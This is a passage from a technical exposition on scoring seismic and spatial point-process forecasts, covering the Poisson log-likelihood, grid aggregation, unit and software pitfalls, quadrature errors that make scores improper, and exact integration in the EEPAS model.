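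With only four cells, we can calculate γ exactly. It is 0.85 for A and 0.30 for B, so both pass.

The simulated counts differ from the observed ones, so log *k*! is no longer a shared constant. If the tester includes the term for B's observed counts but leaves it out of the simulations, every simulated value is exactly −4 and the observed value is −5.79, so γ is 0 and B fails. If the tester makes the opposite mistake, the observed value is −4 and no simulated value can be higher, so γ is 1 whatever the observed counts are.

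Dropping the term from both the observed and simulated scores avoids this mismatch, but it changes the test. Every score for B is then −4, so the test can't detect anything. The test needs the factorials to detect too many events in one cell.

*Magnitude Uncertainties Impact Seismic Rate Estimates, Forecasts and Predictability Experiments* (2007) runs the L-test on many modified versions of the observations to allow for errors in the recorded magnitudes. Even the observed counts can change from one version to the next, so its formula keeps the factorial throughout.

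A forecast of too many events can also pass the one-sided L-test easily. Suppose a forecast puts 0.002 expected events in each of 10,000 cells, for a total of 20, and ten events occur in ten different cells. The observed log-likelihood is −82, but simulated catalogues average −144, because most contain more events and each event in a cell with such a low expected rate lowers the value by 6.2. About 99.5% of simulated values are no higher than the observed one. The forecast passes, although the chance of ten or fewer events with a mean of 20 is only about 1%.

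This problem arose in the Italian evaluation with forecasts for 1998 to 2002, so the evaluation added a conditional L-test. This test compares the observed log-likelihood with those of simulations that contain as many events as actually occurred. Only one forecast failed the ordinary L-test, but four failed the conditional one. The Meletti forecast predicted too many earthquakes and failed only the conditional test, while the Nanjo forecast predicted too few and failed only the ordinary one. pyCSEP includes the conditional test.

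Both versions still rely on the Poisson assumption, so where earthquake numbers vary as much as they do in Italy, a forecast can fail the ordinary L-test too often even if its expected numbers are correct.

### From the grid to the continuous score

The log-likelihood on a grid and the continuous Poisson score differ by an exact amount. Let cell *i* have volume *V*ᵢ (area times duration), expected count *m*ᵢ and observed count *k*ᵢ. The average forecast rate in the cell is $\bar\lambda_i = m_i/V_i$. Replacing log *m*ᵢ by $\log\bar\lambda_i + \log V_i$ gives

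$$\sum_i \log P(k_i) = \left[\sum_i k_i\log\bar\lambda_i - \sum_i m_i\right] + \sum_i k_i\log V_i - \sum_i \log k_i!$$

The bracket is the continuous Poisson score of a forecast whose rate is constant within each cell. The other two sums depend only on the events and the grid. The identity holds for cells of any size, but the bracket uses only the average rate in each cell, so any variation in the forecast within a cell is lost.

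Brehmer and colleagues prove a related result for ever finer grids. Once each cell holds at most one event, every log k! term is zero, and the only correction left is the log volume of each occupied cell. With that correction, the gridded score approaches the continuous score of the original forecast.

The identity also shows why raw totals from different grids aren't comparable. If we merge cell 1 with cell 2 and cell 3 with cell 4 in the example, forecast A's expected counts become 3 and 1, and the observed counts become 4 and 0.

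| Forecast A | Four cells | Two cells |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous score of the averaged rate | −1.92 | −2.38 |
| Sum of *k* log *V* | 0 | 2.77 |
| Minus the sum of log *k*! | −1.79 | −3.18 |
| Gridded log-likelihood | −3.71 | −2.78 |

The gridded log-likelihood rises even though the forecast has become less precise. Both totals are correct log-probabilities, but the second is higher because it specifies less precisely where the events fell. To compare forecasts across grids, the scorer has to undo both corrections and use the continuous scores in the first row.

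The cell volumes affect the L-test too. On a grid of equal cells, the volume term is *N* log *V*, and *N*, the number of events, varies between simulated catalogues. Making the cells smaller therefore lowers the log-likelihood more for catalogues with more events. On a fine enough grid, the ordinary one-sided L-test mainly checks whether more events occurred than the forecast expected. Fixing the number of events removes this effect, because every catalogue then shifts by the same amount.

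### Units

An expected count has no units, so switching from kilometres to metres does not change the gridded log-likelihood, but it does change the continuous score. With rates per square metre instead of per square kilometre, every rate in the example is a million times smaller, and both scores fall by 4 ln(10⁶) = 55.3. A then scores −57.2 and B scores −59.3, and the gap between them is still 2.08.

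Converting the units of only one forecast makes the comparison wrong. If A's rates are per square metre and B's per square kilometre, B seems to win by 53 nats. The same error occurs if one modeller supplies expected counts per cell, another supplies rates per unit area, and the scorer puts both into the event term without converting them. For RELM's cells of 0.1° by 0.1°, the correction depends on the event's latitude, because a cell covers about 105 square kilometres at 32° and 92 at 42°.

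Units can also change the result of a test on one forecast. *EarthquakeNPP* describes a pseudo-likelihood test that adds up the log rates at the events, subtracts the expected number of events, and leaves out the factorial for both observed and simulated catalogues. The number of events varies between simulations, so a change of units shifts some catalogues' scores more than others. For forecast B, γ is 1 with rates per square kilometre per week, because every catalogue scores −4. With rates per square metre, γ is 0.57. A conditional version of the test, with the number of events fixed, would give the same γ in any units.

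### How software treats the term

PyTorch's *PoissonNLLLoss*, from a widely used machine-learning library, computes a penalty. It leaves out the factorial unless the user sets `full=True`, and PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.poisson_nll_loss* has the same default. The full version uses Stirling's approximation for counts above 1:

$$\log k! \approx k\log k - k + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi k)$$

For counts of 0 and 1 it adds zero, the exact value of log k!. MindSpore, another machine-learning library, also lets users omit the term or approximate it. The statistics package statsmodels includes the exact term in its Poisson log-likelihood.

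Sherpa, a fitting package used in astronomy, drops the factorial from its `cstat` statistic but adds another term that depends only on the data. It also reverses the sign and doubles the result:

$$C = 2\sum_i\left[m_i - k_i + k_i\log\frac{k_i}{m_i}\right]$$

This is zero when every expected count equals the observed count, so it measures how far a forecast falls short of the best possible score. The table gives the values of these formulas for A and B, summed over the four cells.

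| Formula | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, `full=False` | 1.92 | 4.00 | 2.08 |
| PyTorch, `full=True` | 3.68 | 5.76 | 2.08 |
| statsmodels | −3.71 | −5.79 | 2.08 |
| Sherpa, `cstat` | 2.43 | 6.59 | 4.16 |

Two other PyTorch defaults can cause larger errors than leaving out the factorial. The function averages over cells instead of summing, so A's penalty is 0.48. It also treats the input as the logarithm of the expected count. A user who enters A's expected count of 2 for cell 1 with the default setting gets the penalty for an expected count of e², or 7.4. If the user changes the setting, the function adds a small constant inside the log, which matters for expected counts near zero.

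Stirling's approximation gives 1.764 for log 3!, while the exact value is 1.792. The error is largest at a count of 2, where it is 0.041. Across a thousand cells with two events each, it adds up to 41 nats. The error cancels when two forecasts scored with the same function are compared, but it could reverse a close comparison with a negative binomial whose log-probability another package computed exactly.

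## What is lost when rates are added up over grid cells?

Forecasters in RELM and CSEP do not supply a rate at every point. They supply one number per cell, so whatever their models imply about the inside of a cell never reaches the scorer. Suppose that each number is the exact expected count, the integral of the rate over the cell (reading the rate off at the cell's centre adds errors of its own). Without the log *k*! term, the score is then

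$$S_{\text{cell}} = \sum_i \left(k_i \log m_i - m_i\right)$$

where *m*ᵢ is the forecast count in cell *i* and *k*ᵢ the observed one. As with the rate at a point, the average score is highest when each *m*ᵢ equals the true expected count *m*ᵢ\*, so the score is strictly proper for the list of expected counts, whether or not the events are Poisson.

The Poisson log-likelihood computed from cell totals is not strictly proper for the rate itself, because two rate maps with the same integral over every cell get the same score whatever events occur. Harte also objected, as Brehmer and colleagues report, that a grid loses information because a model's behaviour inside the cells has no effect on the evaluation. The reply to the complaint about Poisson counts doesn't answer this objection, because the information is missing from the expected score too.

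Adding up rates over grid cells can hide large errors when events concentrate in small areas. Suppose the true rate is a circular Gaussian hump holding one expected event, with a standard deviation of 1 km, and a forecaster places the same hump 3 km too far east. Under the continuous score, the forecast scores 3²/2 = 4.5 nats below the true rate on average. If both humps lie in a cell 10 km wide, centred midway between them, the expected difference on the grid is less than 0.01 nats. CSEP's usual cells measure 0.1° by 0.1°, or about 11 km from north to south, so a test on them could easily miss a mistake about which of two neighbouring faults is active.

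### Merging cells can only shrink the expected loss

Take several cells with true expected counts *a*ᵢ and forecast counts *b*ᵢ, and let *a* and *b* be their totals. Before merging, the expected loss is

$$\sum_i \left[a_i\log\frac{a_i}{b_i} - a_i + b_i\right]$$

and afterwards it is *a* log(*a*/*b*) − *a* + *b*. The last two terms add up to the same amount either way, so only the logarithmic part can change. The log-sum inequality states that

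$$\sum_i a_i\log\frac{a_i}{b_i} \;\ge\; a\log\frac{a}{b}$$

To prove it, subtract the left side from the right and use the fact that log *u* is never more than *u* − 1:

$$a\log\frac{a}{b} - \sum_i a_i\log\frac{a_i}{b_i} = \sum_i a_i\log\frac{a\,b_i}{b\,a_i} \;\le\; \sum_i\left(\frac{a\,b_i}{b} - a_i\right) = a - a = 0$$

The two sides are equal only if *b*ᵢ/*a*ᵢ is the same in every cell, that is, if the forecast is wrong by the same factor throughout the merged area.

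Suppose the true counts in two cells are (2, 1) and the forecast is (1, 2). The expected loss is 2 log 2 + log ½ = log 2, or 0.69 nats. Merging the cells makes the true count and the forecast both 3, so the loss is zero.

Merging cells can also reverse a ranking. A second forecaster who reports (2.2, 1.1) has the right pattern but a total 10% too high, and loses 0.014 nats on either grid. This forecaster scores far better than the one who reported (1, 2) on two cells, but slightly worse on the merged cell. Both rankings are correct for the quantity scored, since the second forecaster does have the worse total.

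The inequality holds on average but can fail for a single outcome. If one event falls in the first cell and two in the second, the forecast (1, 2) scores 0.69 nats higher than the true rates when the cells are scored separately. Merging the cells removes this advantage, which is due to chance.

Merging cells in real forecasts helps show how much of the difference between them depends on fine detail. In the Italian comparison, Brehmer and colleagues also added up the forecasts and the observed counts over squares 11 cells wide, centred on each cell in turn. The LM model's advantage over FMC was still clearest in central Italy, so it can't have come only from placing earthquakes one or two cells closer to where they struck. FMC did better in the sea areas around Sicily.

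### How the gridded score approaches the continuous one

The split of the loss into size and shape, applied inside each cell, gives the exact amount that a grid hides. Let *q*ᵢ\* and *q*ᵢ be the true and forecast rates in cell *i*, each rescaled to integrate to 1 over the cell *B*ᵢ. The continuous loss is then

$$L(\lambda) = \sum_i\left[m_i^*\log\frac{m_i^*}{m_i} - m_i^* + m_i\right] + \sum_i m_i^*\int_{B_i} q_i^*\log\frac{q_i^*}{q_i}\,dx$$

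The first sum is the loss measured on the grid. The second is the loss that the grid score leaves out, and it shrinks quickly as the cells get smaller if both rates are smooth. Let *g* be the change in log(λ\*/λ) per unit of distance. A small square cell of width *h* contributes about *m*ᵢ\**g*²*h*²/24 to the second sum, so halving the width of every cell reduces that sum to about a quarter.

Brehmer and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the score itself, their Proposition 4. They take a sequence of grids in which each subdivides the one before, and in which any two distinct points eventually fall into different cells. With *V*ᵢ for the volume of cell *i*, and higher scores being better, the result is

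$$\sum_i\left(k_i\log m_i - m_i\right) - \sum_{i:\,k_i>0}\log V_i \;\longrightarrow\; S(\lambda)$$

The mass term is the same on every grid, so the proof only has to cover the event term. Once the grid is fine enough that no cell contains two events, each event contributes log *m*ᵢ − log *V*ᵢ, the log of the average forecast rate in its cell. As the cell shrinks around the event, this average approaches the rate at the event. This can fail, for example when an event falls exactly on a jump in the rate, but such exceptions have probability zero.

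The published correction has one log *V*ᵢ for each occupied cell, whereas the exact identity between the gridded and continuous scores has one for each event. The two agree when no cell holds more than one event, but otherwise they can differ greatly. For three events in a cell of volume 0.01, the identity gives 3 log 0.01 = −13.8 and the published correction gives −4.6. Neither depends on the forecast, so comparisons between forecasts are unaffected, but the identity is the one to use when computing the continuous score of a coarse forecast.

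Recorded events can violate the assumption that a fine enough grid separates them, though the identity still holds when they do. If a catalogue rounds its coordinates, two earthquakes may have the same recorded epicentre, and no spatial grid can put them in different cells.

In their 2021 version, Brehmer and colleagues tested how quickly the corrected gridded score converges to the continuous one on a unit square with about 23 expected events per pattern. They integrated six smooth rate maps over grids from 1 by 1 to 35 by 35 and compared the two scores over 200 repetitions. As the grid became finer, the gap closed faster for some maps than for others. Multiplying a map by a constant did not change the gap, because the constant adds the same amount to both scores. The kind of process that generated the events also had little effect on it.

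They also ran the usual significance tests on the gridded scores. With grids of about 10 by 10 cells or more, the tests favored the true rate about as often as they did with the continuous score.

This happened while the cells were still much too large to separate the events. In a Poisson pattern with their true rate, about three pairs of events share a cell on the 10-by-10 grid, and even on the 35-by-35 grid about one pattern in five has a cell with more than one event. Comparing forecasts only requires cells small enough that the ratio between the forecast rates is nearly constant within each cell.

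By the formula for the hidden loss, if log(λ\*/λ) changes steadily across the square, an *n*-by-*n* grid hides about 1/*n*² of the loss from the wrong shape. A 10-by-10 grid hides about 1%, which is why a hundred cells were enough.

Sharply peaked rates need much smaller cells. For the two humps 3 km apart, log(λ\*/λ) changes by 3 for every kilometre from west to east. Adding up the rates over cells half a kilometre wide would lose about 0.09 of the 4.5 nats, but a region 1,000 km square would need four million of these cells. Brehmer and colleagues regard their Italian evaluation as essentially a comparison of rates, citing the proposition. That is reasonable for broad differences between the models. But the proposition is about ever finer grids, so it doesn't establish that 8,993 cells are enough for the hours after a large earthquake, when most of the forecast rate may lie within a few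 kilometres of one fault.

A forecaster who can supply the rate at any point can avoid the problem by using the continuous score. Some models have no explicit formula for the rate, and the Italian forecasting system had produced only expected counts, so both had to be scored on a grid.

### Forecasts over intervals of time

Adding up rates over time has a similar effect. A five-year forecast with one count per cell gets the same score whether the earthquakes come in the first month or the last. Vere-Jones studied this case in the 1990s using a slightly different score, which Brehmer and colleagues describe.

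Divide a period of length *T* into intervals. For each one, the model gives a probability *p*ᵢ that at least one event will occur, and a constant-rate Poisson process gives a probability *q*ᵢ. Let *X*ᵢ be 1 if an event occurs and 0 if none does. The information gain per unit time is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_i\left[X_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i} + (1-X_i)\log\frac{1-p_i}{1-q_i}\right]$$

A modeller can calculate *p*ᵢ exactly even for a self-exciting process. The probability that an interval stays empty depends only on the rate that applies while no new event occurs, so the modeller can fix the history at the start of the interval and integrate the resulting rate over the interval.

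The gain depends on the choice of intervals, but it has a ceiling. Daley and Vere-Jones (2004), in *Scoring probability forecasts for point processes*, show that its average, for forecasts over any discrete time intervals, cannot exceed the entropy rate of the process. For a process whose statistical behaviour doesn't change over time, let λ\*(*t*) be the true conditional intensity and λ̄ its average, which is also the rate of the reference process. The ceiling is

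$$G = \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda^*(t)\log\frac{\lambda^*(t)}{\bar\lambda}\right]$$

With the correct probabilities, the average gain approaches *G* as the intervals become finer. *G* therefore measures how predictable the process is, relative to a forecaster who knows only the average rate. If the true rate never varies, *G* is zero and no choice of intervals can make the average gain positive.

Suppose the rate alternates between 1.8 and 0.2 events a day, changing at midnight on a known schedule, with an average of 1. Over a full cycle, the highest expected log-likelihood gain over a constant forecast of 1 event a day averages 0.37 nats a day.

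| Length of interval | Average gain (nats per day) |
|---|---|
| Two days | 0 |
| One day, starting at midnight | 0.26 |
| One hour | 0.36 |
| Limit | 0.37 |

Two-day intervals always contain one busy day and one quiet day, so the model's probabilities are the same as the reference's. With one-day intervals, the rate is constant inside each interval, and a score that used counts would reach the full 0.37. This score falls short because it depends only on whether an event occurred, and busy days often have two or more. One-hour intervals lose little because a second event within the hour is rare.

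More information is lost when earthquakes come in sequences, because the forecast for an interval can't use events inside it. A daily forecast, for example, can't use the first few hours of a sequence to update its rates for the rest of the day. Shorter intervals recover this information too. Brehmer and colleagues prove that as the intervals shrink, the score approaches the continuous score of the conditional intensity, after a correction for the length of each interval that contains events.

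### Choosing a grid in practice

Very fine grids take a lot of computation. Khawaja, Schorlemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Resolution Grids in Earthquake Forecasting*, point out that CSEP's 0.1° grid has 7,682 cells in California but 6.48 million for the whole globe. Dividing each cell into magnitude bins brings the global total to more than 200 million, and one consistency test on so many bins can take several hours. Yet all 28,465 earthquakes of magnitude 5.15 and above between 1976 and 2013 fell in fewer than 1% of the global cells.

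The 0.1° cell size was chosen partly because it roughly matches the accuracy of earthquake locations. Location errors blur the pattern of recorded epicentres, so those epicentres can't be used to test detail much finer than the errors, with or without a grid.

Khawaja and colleagues propose small cells where earthquakes are common and large ones elsewhere. They use a quadtree, which splits a square map of the world into four squares, then keeps splitting any square that holds more than a chosen number of past earthquakes, unless it has reached a minimum size. With a limit of ten earthquakes, this gave 8,089 cells, 72 of which were at the minimum size but still held more than ten. The map projection leaves out everything beyond 85.05° north and south, which excluded 28 earthquakes.

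The test of this idea used a deliberately simple model, which assumes that each cell's past rate will continue and gives cells without past earthquakes a small rate proportional to their area. The learning period was 1976 to 2013, and the test period, 2014 to 2019, had 4,869 earthquakes. The forecast on the 8,089-cell grid scored higher than one on a uniform grid of 4.2 million cells. It also had the highest information gain per earthquake of seven quadtree grids, ahead of both coarser and finer ones.

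For a fixed forecast, merging cells can only shrink the expected loss. That inequality doesn't apply to this experiment, because changing the grid also changed the forecast. The model estimated each cell's rate from the earthquakes inside it, and the finer grids did worse because their small cells contained few earthquakes to learn from.

A rough calculation shows when splitting a cell into four is worthwhile. If the test period is *r* times as long as the learning period and past counts are Poisson, random error in a cell's past count lowers the expected log-likelihood by about *r*/2 nats, however active the cell is. The split adds three cells, so it increases this loss by about 3*r*/2 nats. If the original cell had *n* past events, it should have about *rn* in the test period. The finer map raises the log-likelihood by an average of *D* nats per event, where *D* is the Kullback-Leibler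 divergence between the events' true distribution over the four quarters and an even one. The split should therefore improve the score if *D* is greater than about 1.5/*n*.

With ten past events, *D* must exceed 0.15, which it does if one quarter of the cell has half of the activity and the others have 20%, 20% and 10%. With two past events, it must exceed 0.75, and its maximum is log 4, or 1.39. The approximation is poor for such small counts, but it suggests why the finest of the seven grids, which split any cell with more than one earthquake, made its cells too small. Ten earthquakes per cell is not a general rule, because the same trade-off wouldn't apply to a model that smooths past earthquakes over neighbouring areas.

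The saving in computing time is easier to generalise. A conditional L-test took 20.6 minutes on the 0.1° global grid and 2.6 seconds on the quadtree grid. Khawaja and colleagues also suggest that having so many more cells than earthquakes may weaken the tests. That may be true of tests that check one forecast against simulated catalogues, but empty cells don't weaken a comparison of two forecasts, because they contribute only to the mass term, which is the same on any grid.

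If modellers choose their own grids, the scorer needs a way to compare forecasts across them. Quadtree cells nest, so wherever two quadtree grids differ, several cells of one exactly fill one cell of the other. The smaller cells from each grid make up a common grid. Overlaying two sets of irregular polygons would usually create fragments that belong to neither set. Khawaja and colleagues recommend comparing forecasts at the finest resolution that any of them uses, because merging cells would remove the advantage of a modeller with more detailed data. To move a coarse forecast to a finer grid, they divide each cell's expected count among the smaller cells in proportion to area.

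Alternatively, the scorer can divide each expected count by the area of its cell and use the resulting rates in the continuous score, without a common grid. Khawaja and colleagues tried both methods on their seven forecasts and got the same results. The results must match because splitting a count in proportion to area changes neither the forecast rate at any earthquake nor the total expected count.

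## What goes wrong when the integral is estimated from rates at grid points?

When a forecaster supplies a rate at every point, the scorer can look up the exact rate at each event. The mass term takes more work, because many models have no formula for the integral of their rate. A common shortcut lays a grid of points *g*ⱼ over the region, assigns each point the volume *V*ⱼ of the cell around it, and computes

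$$S_{\text{grid}}(\lambda) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\lambda(x_i) - \sum_j V_j\,\lambda(g_j)$$

Estimating an integral by a weighted sum like this is called quadrature. It works well if the rate changes little from one grid point to the next. Problems arise because the event term uses the rate wherever events occurred, while the mass term uses it only at the grid points.

### A narrow peak on a coarse grid

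Suppose a forecast is a single round Gaussian peak with one expected event, and the grid points are 1 unit apart. The rate at the centre is 1/(2πσ²), where σ is the standard deviation. For σ = 0.1 this is 15.9, so if a grid point sits on the centre, the estimated integral is 15.9 instead of 1. If the centre lies midway between four grid points, the estimate is close to zero.

| Standard deviation | Mass with the peak on a grid point | Mass with the peak midway between four |
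|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.9 | 0.0000000009 |
| 0.25 | 2.55 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.029 | 0.971 |
| 1 | 1.00000001 | 0.99999999 |

If one event occurs at the centre of the narrowest peak, the exact score is log 15.9 − 1 = 1.77. The shortcut gives −13.1 with the first grid and 2.77 with the second, although only the position of the grid has changed.

The Poisson summation formula explains why the error vanishes so quickly as the peak gets wider. Take one dimension first, with a peak *g* of mass 1, grid spacing *h* and the peak's centre at *c*. The estimated mass is

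$$M(c) = h\sum_n g(nh - c)$$

Moving the peak by one full spacing leaves this sum unchanged, so *M* is a periodic function of *c* and we can write it as a Fourier series. To find each coefficient, we integrate *M* times a wave over one period. The terms of the sum cover successive stretches of the line, which together make up the whole line, so the coefficient is the Fourier transform of *g* at frequency *k*/*h*. For a Gaussian, that gives

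$$M(c) = 1 + 2\sum_{k\ge1} e^{-2\pi^2k^2\sigma^2/h^2}\cos\frac{2\pi k c}{h}$$

The leading 1 is the correct mass, and the cosine terms are the error. A round peak in two dimensions is the product of two such peaks, so its largest error is about 4 exp(−2π²σ²/*h*²) once the peak is reasonably wide. This is 2.9% at σ = *h*/2 and about one part in a hundred million at σ = *h*. As a rule of thumb, the grid spacing should be at most twice the standard deviation of the narrowest peak, and a spacing of one standard deviation is ample.

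The rule allows too wide a spacing for peaks that are less smooth than a Gaussian. In the ETAS model that *EarthquakeNPP* uses, the rate around a past earthquake falls as a power of *r*² + *R*², where *r* is the distance and *R* sets the width of the core. If the power is 1.5, a spacing of *R* gives an error of up to 0.8%, and a spacing of 2*R* gives an error of up to 24%.

### Why the shortcut makes the score improper

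Under the shortcut, rate placed between grid points costs nothing, but it still earns credit when an event falls there. Suppose events are spread evenly at a true rate λ\* over a large square, with grid points at whole-number coordinates. A forecaster could report

$$\lambda(x,y) = \lambda^*\exp\left\{a\left[\sin^2(\pi x) + \sin^2(\pi y)\right]\right\}$$

This map is smooth. Both sines are zero at every grid point, so the estimated mass is the same as for the true rate. Everywhere else the reported rate is higher, and the exponent averages *a*, so the forecaster gains *a* nats per event on average. The forecaster can make *a* as large as they like, so the expected score has no upper limit.

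With ten expected events and *a* = 2, the shortcut gives this map an average score 20 nats above that of the true map. But this map's actual expected count is 118, so its exact score would average 88 nats below the true map's.

A model trained to maximise the shortcut score can learn such a pattern without anyone intending it. Training raises the rate at the events and lowers it at the grid points, and only the model's smoothness limits the rate elsewhere. A flexible model can also inflate its training score when the integral is exact, by putting a narrow spike on every training event, but it will then score poorly on new events, which fall elsewhere. New events would not reveal rate hidden between grid points if the test used the same grid, because nearly all of them would also fall between the points. A simple check is to recompute the mass on a finer grid, or on one shifted by half a cell,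 and see whether the score changes.

### Using the same field in both terms

The surest remedy is to use one and the same rate map, or field, in the event term and the mass term. If the scorer holds the rate constant at *r*ⱼ throughout cell *j*, the score is

$$\sum_j\left(k_j\log r_j - V_j r_j\right)$$

where *k*ⱼ is the number of events in the cell. The sum in the mass term is now the exact integral of the field. Raising *r*ⱼ always costs *V*ⱼ per unit, so there is nowhere to hide rate, and the score is strictly proper for the average rate in each cell, just as it is for expected counts.

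The score still depends on how *r*ⱼ is obtained. The table gives the narrow peak's score under each of four methods, with σ = 0.1 and one event at the peak's centre.

| Method | Peak on a grid point | Peak midway between four |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rate and exact integral | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Shortcut | −13.1 | 2.77 |
| Rate at the grid point, in both terms | −13.1 | −22.2 |
| Average rate over the cell, in both terms | −1.00 | −2.39 |

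Taking each cell's rate from its grid point can badly misrepresent a forecast, but the forecaster can't improve the score by putting rate between the points. Cell averages lose the detail inside each cell, as any grid does, but they preserve the total expected number of events.

Statisticians often use a constant rate per cell when fitting a model. *Analyzing spatial point processes degraded by displacement and imperfect detection* (2026) models events with blurred locations, some of which observers missed. It holds the resulting rate constant in each cell and uses it for both the counts and the integral.

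The same approach is the oldest way to fit a log-Gaussian Cox process, in which the log of the rate is a random Gaussian surface. According to *Cross Validation for the log Gaussian Cox Process* (Montcho, Rue and colleagues, 2026), the main drawback of this lattice method is that one grid has to approximate the integral, the event locations and the random surface, and the integral is typically the largest source of error.

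A newer method also keeps the exact event locations and estimates the integral from separate points, but its model limits the damage. The log of the rate is linear between the nodes of a mesh, so the rate can't peak between them. If the nodes are also integration points, the mass term includes every peak, and the estimate errs on the high side. For example, along a line between nodes with rates of 1 and 10, the true average rate is 3.9, but the average of the two ends is 5.5.

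Montcho and colleagues also derive a version with one term per node, β log λ − αλ. The method splits each event among the surrounding nodes. Here β is the node's share of the nearby events, and α is its share of the integration weights. Each term has a finite maximum as long as α is positive. If a node had no integration point nearby, α would be zero and the rate there could grow without limit.

The cross-validation leaves out one region at a time and scores the model's prediction for it. Each region has its own integration points, so a small region with few points can have a poor score simply because its integral is inaccurate.

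More integration points bring the fitted model closer to the one with the exact integral. For events on networks such as streets, *Log-Gaussian Cox Processes on General Metric Graphs* (2025) proves a bound on the distance between the approximate and exact posterior distributions of the random surface. With *p* integration points, the bound shrinks as 1/*p* for the smoother of two kinds of surface and almost as fast as 1/√*p* for the rougher one. Using four times as many points therefore cuts the bound to a quarter for the smoother surface but only to about half for the rougher one.

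For smooth surfaces, the error can be too small to matter. *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Spatial Point Patterns Using the Palm Likelihood* (2025) compared fits with and without discretisation on ten simulated log-Gaussian Cox patterns of about 300 events each, using a related likelihood based on the rate of other events around each event. The fits differed negligibly, and finer discretisation helped only slightly.

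### Random points

Instead of using a fixed grid, the scorer can draw *M* points uniformly at random and multiply the average rate at those points by the region's volume. This Monte Carlo estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value is the true mass. The score subtracts the estimate without transforming it, so the expected score is also correct and the score remains strictly proper. The forecaster must commit to the rates before the scorer draws the points.

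The price is noise. If the region has volume |*A*|, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{M}\left(|A|\int\lambda^2\,dx - \Lambda^2\right)$$

For the narrow peak in a 10-by-10 region, the true integral is 1, but an estimate from 100 random points has a standard deviation of 2.8. Using 10,000 points reduces the standard deviation to 0.28, and reducing it to 0.01 would take about eight million.

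When the peak is wide enough, a regular grid is far more accurate than the same number of random points. With σ = 0.5, the estimate from a hundred grid points is never off by more than 3%, while the estimate from a hundred random points has a standard deviation of 0.56. Shifting the whole grid by a random amount keeps the grid's accuracy and makes the estimate unbiased, because the cosines in the error formula average to zero over all possible shifts.

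Neural models often estimate the integral from rates at random points. *Multivariate Spatio-Temporal Neural Hawkes Processes* (2026), which extends a self-exciting neural model from time to space and time, samples points over the whole region and period. *Variational Neural Temporal Point Process* (2022) draws separate random times in each gap between events. If the software draws new points at every training step, the model can't learn to keep its rate low only at those points. Reusing one set of points makes them a fixed, irregular grid.

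Even an unbiased estimate of the integral biases the score if the score uses the estimate's logarithm. *Score Matching for Estimating Finite Point Processes* (2025) describes a way to train a model without integrals, but computing the model's log-likelihood on test data still requires them. The spatial part needs normalising, so the formula subtracts the log of an integral for every event. The log of an unbiased noisy estimate is too low on average, by about half the squared relative error, so subtracting it makes the score too high. A random error of 30% in the estimate would add roughly 0.045 nats per event, and a model with a noisier estimate would gain more.

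### Berman-Turner weights

Berman and Turner's method, published in 1992, puts integration points at the events themselves as well as at a set of dummy points. One usual way to choose the weights is to cut the region into tiles and divide each tile's area equally among the events and dummy points inside it. With *w*ⱼ for the weight of point *j*, and *y*ⱼ equal to 1/*w*ⱼ at an event and 0 at a dummy point, the score becomes

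$$\sum_j w_j\left(y_j\log\lambda_j - \lambda_j\right)$$

This has the form of a weighted Poisson regression, so standard statistical software can fit the model. It also evaluates the rate at the same points in both terms, so raising the rate at an event now also raises the estimated integral, which is subtracted from the score. The event's contribution, log λ − *w*λ, is highest at λ = 1/*w*, so the score has an upper limit.

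With Berman-Turner weights, the score still isn't proper if the forecaster knows where the dummy points are. Suppose each tile has an area of 1, one dummy point and a Poisson number of events with mean 1. The forecaster can report a rate near zero at the dummy points, so that a tile without events subtracts almost nothing from the score. The expected score is then highest when the forecaster reports a rate of about 2.7 everywhere else, although the true rate is 1. Berman-Turner weights are safe for fitting smooth models, whose rates can't dip sharply at isolated points, but a scorer comparing flexible forecasts should check the integral another way.

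### Exact formulas and the EEPAS model

Some models need no numerical estimate. EEPAS, short for Every Earthquake a Precursor According to Scale, is an earthquake model in which each past earthquake raises the expected rate of larger ones in the months and years that follow. Its spatial humps are Gaussian, and *The EEPAS Model Revisited* integrates each hump exactly over a rectangle from *X*₁ to *X*₂ and *Y*₁ to *Y*₂:

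$$\frac14\left[\operatorname{erf}\frac{X_2-x_i}{\sqrt2\,\sigma_i}-\operatorname{erf}\frac{X_1-x_i}{\sqrt2\,\sigma_i}\right]\left[\operatorname{erf}\frac{Y_2-y_i}{\sqrt2\,\sigma_i}-\operatorname{erf}\frac{Y_1-y_i}{\sqrt2\,\sigma_i}\right]$$

Here (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) is the earthquake's epicentre, σᵢ is the width of its hump, and erf is the error function, which numerical libraries compute quickly. If the region consists of several rectangles, the software adds up their integrals.

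The exact formula matters greatly in the Italian application, where the study region consists of square cells 42 km wide. In the aftershock model that helps set the weights for EEPAS, the hump around a magnitude 5 earthquake has a standard deviation of only 1.9 km. If the software had multiplied each cell's area by the rate at its centre, an earthquake at the centre of a cell would have contributed 80 times its correct mass.

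The background part of the forecast uses a different spatial hump, which the software integrates numerically. The software has an accurate mode, which keeps subdividing the intervals where the estimated error is largest, and a fast mode, which uses a fixed grid. *The EEPAS Model Revisited* recommends the fast mode for intermediate steps of fitting smooth terms and the accurate mode for final evaluations that need high precision.

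It also checks that the fitted background forecast has the right total. The integral came to 27, the number of target earthquakes in Italy from 1990 to 2011. The two agree because maximizing the Poisson score makes the integral equal the observed count for any model with a free overall scale. However, the check can miss quadrature error, because an inaccurate estimate of the integral would also equal 27 if it were used in the fit. To detect the error, the user has to recompute the integral by a more accurate method.

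### Rates that spike just after an event

In self-exciting models, the rate has narrow peaks in time as well as space. The aftershock rate in the Italian application is proportional to 0.2/(*t* + 0.03)^1.2, with *t* in days since the earthquake. The exact integral of this expression over the first day is 1.02. Estimating it from a single value halfway through the day gives 0.43, and using ten evenly spaced values gives 0.92, which is still 10% too low.

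If the points are instead spaced evenly in log(*t* + 0.03), most of them fall soon after the earthquake, and even a single point, at three and a half hours, gives 1.00. The software only has to multiply the rate by *t* + 0.03 to allow for the change of variable.

*Spatio-temporal coarse-grained Hawkes processes* (2026) studies the error from evaluating a self-exciting model at discrete times. For the cases it bounds, the error is at most a constant times the square of the time step. The constant depends on how steeply the triggering rate changes, so a sharp spike still requires a small step.

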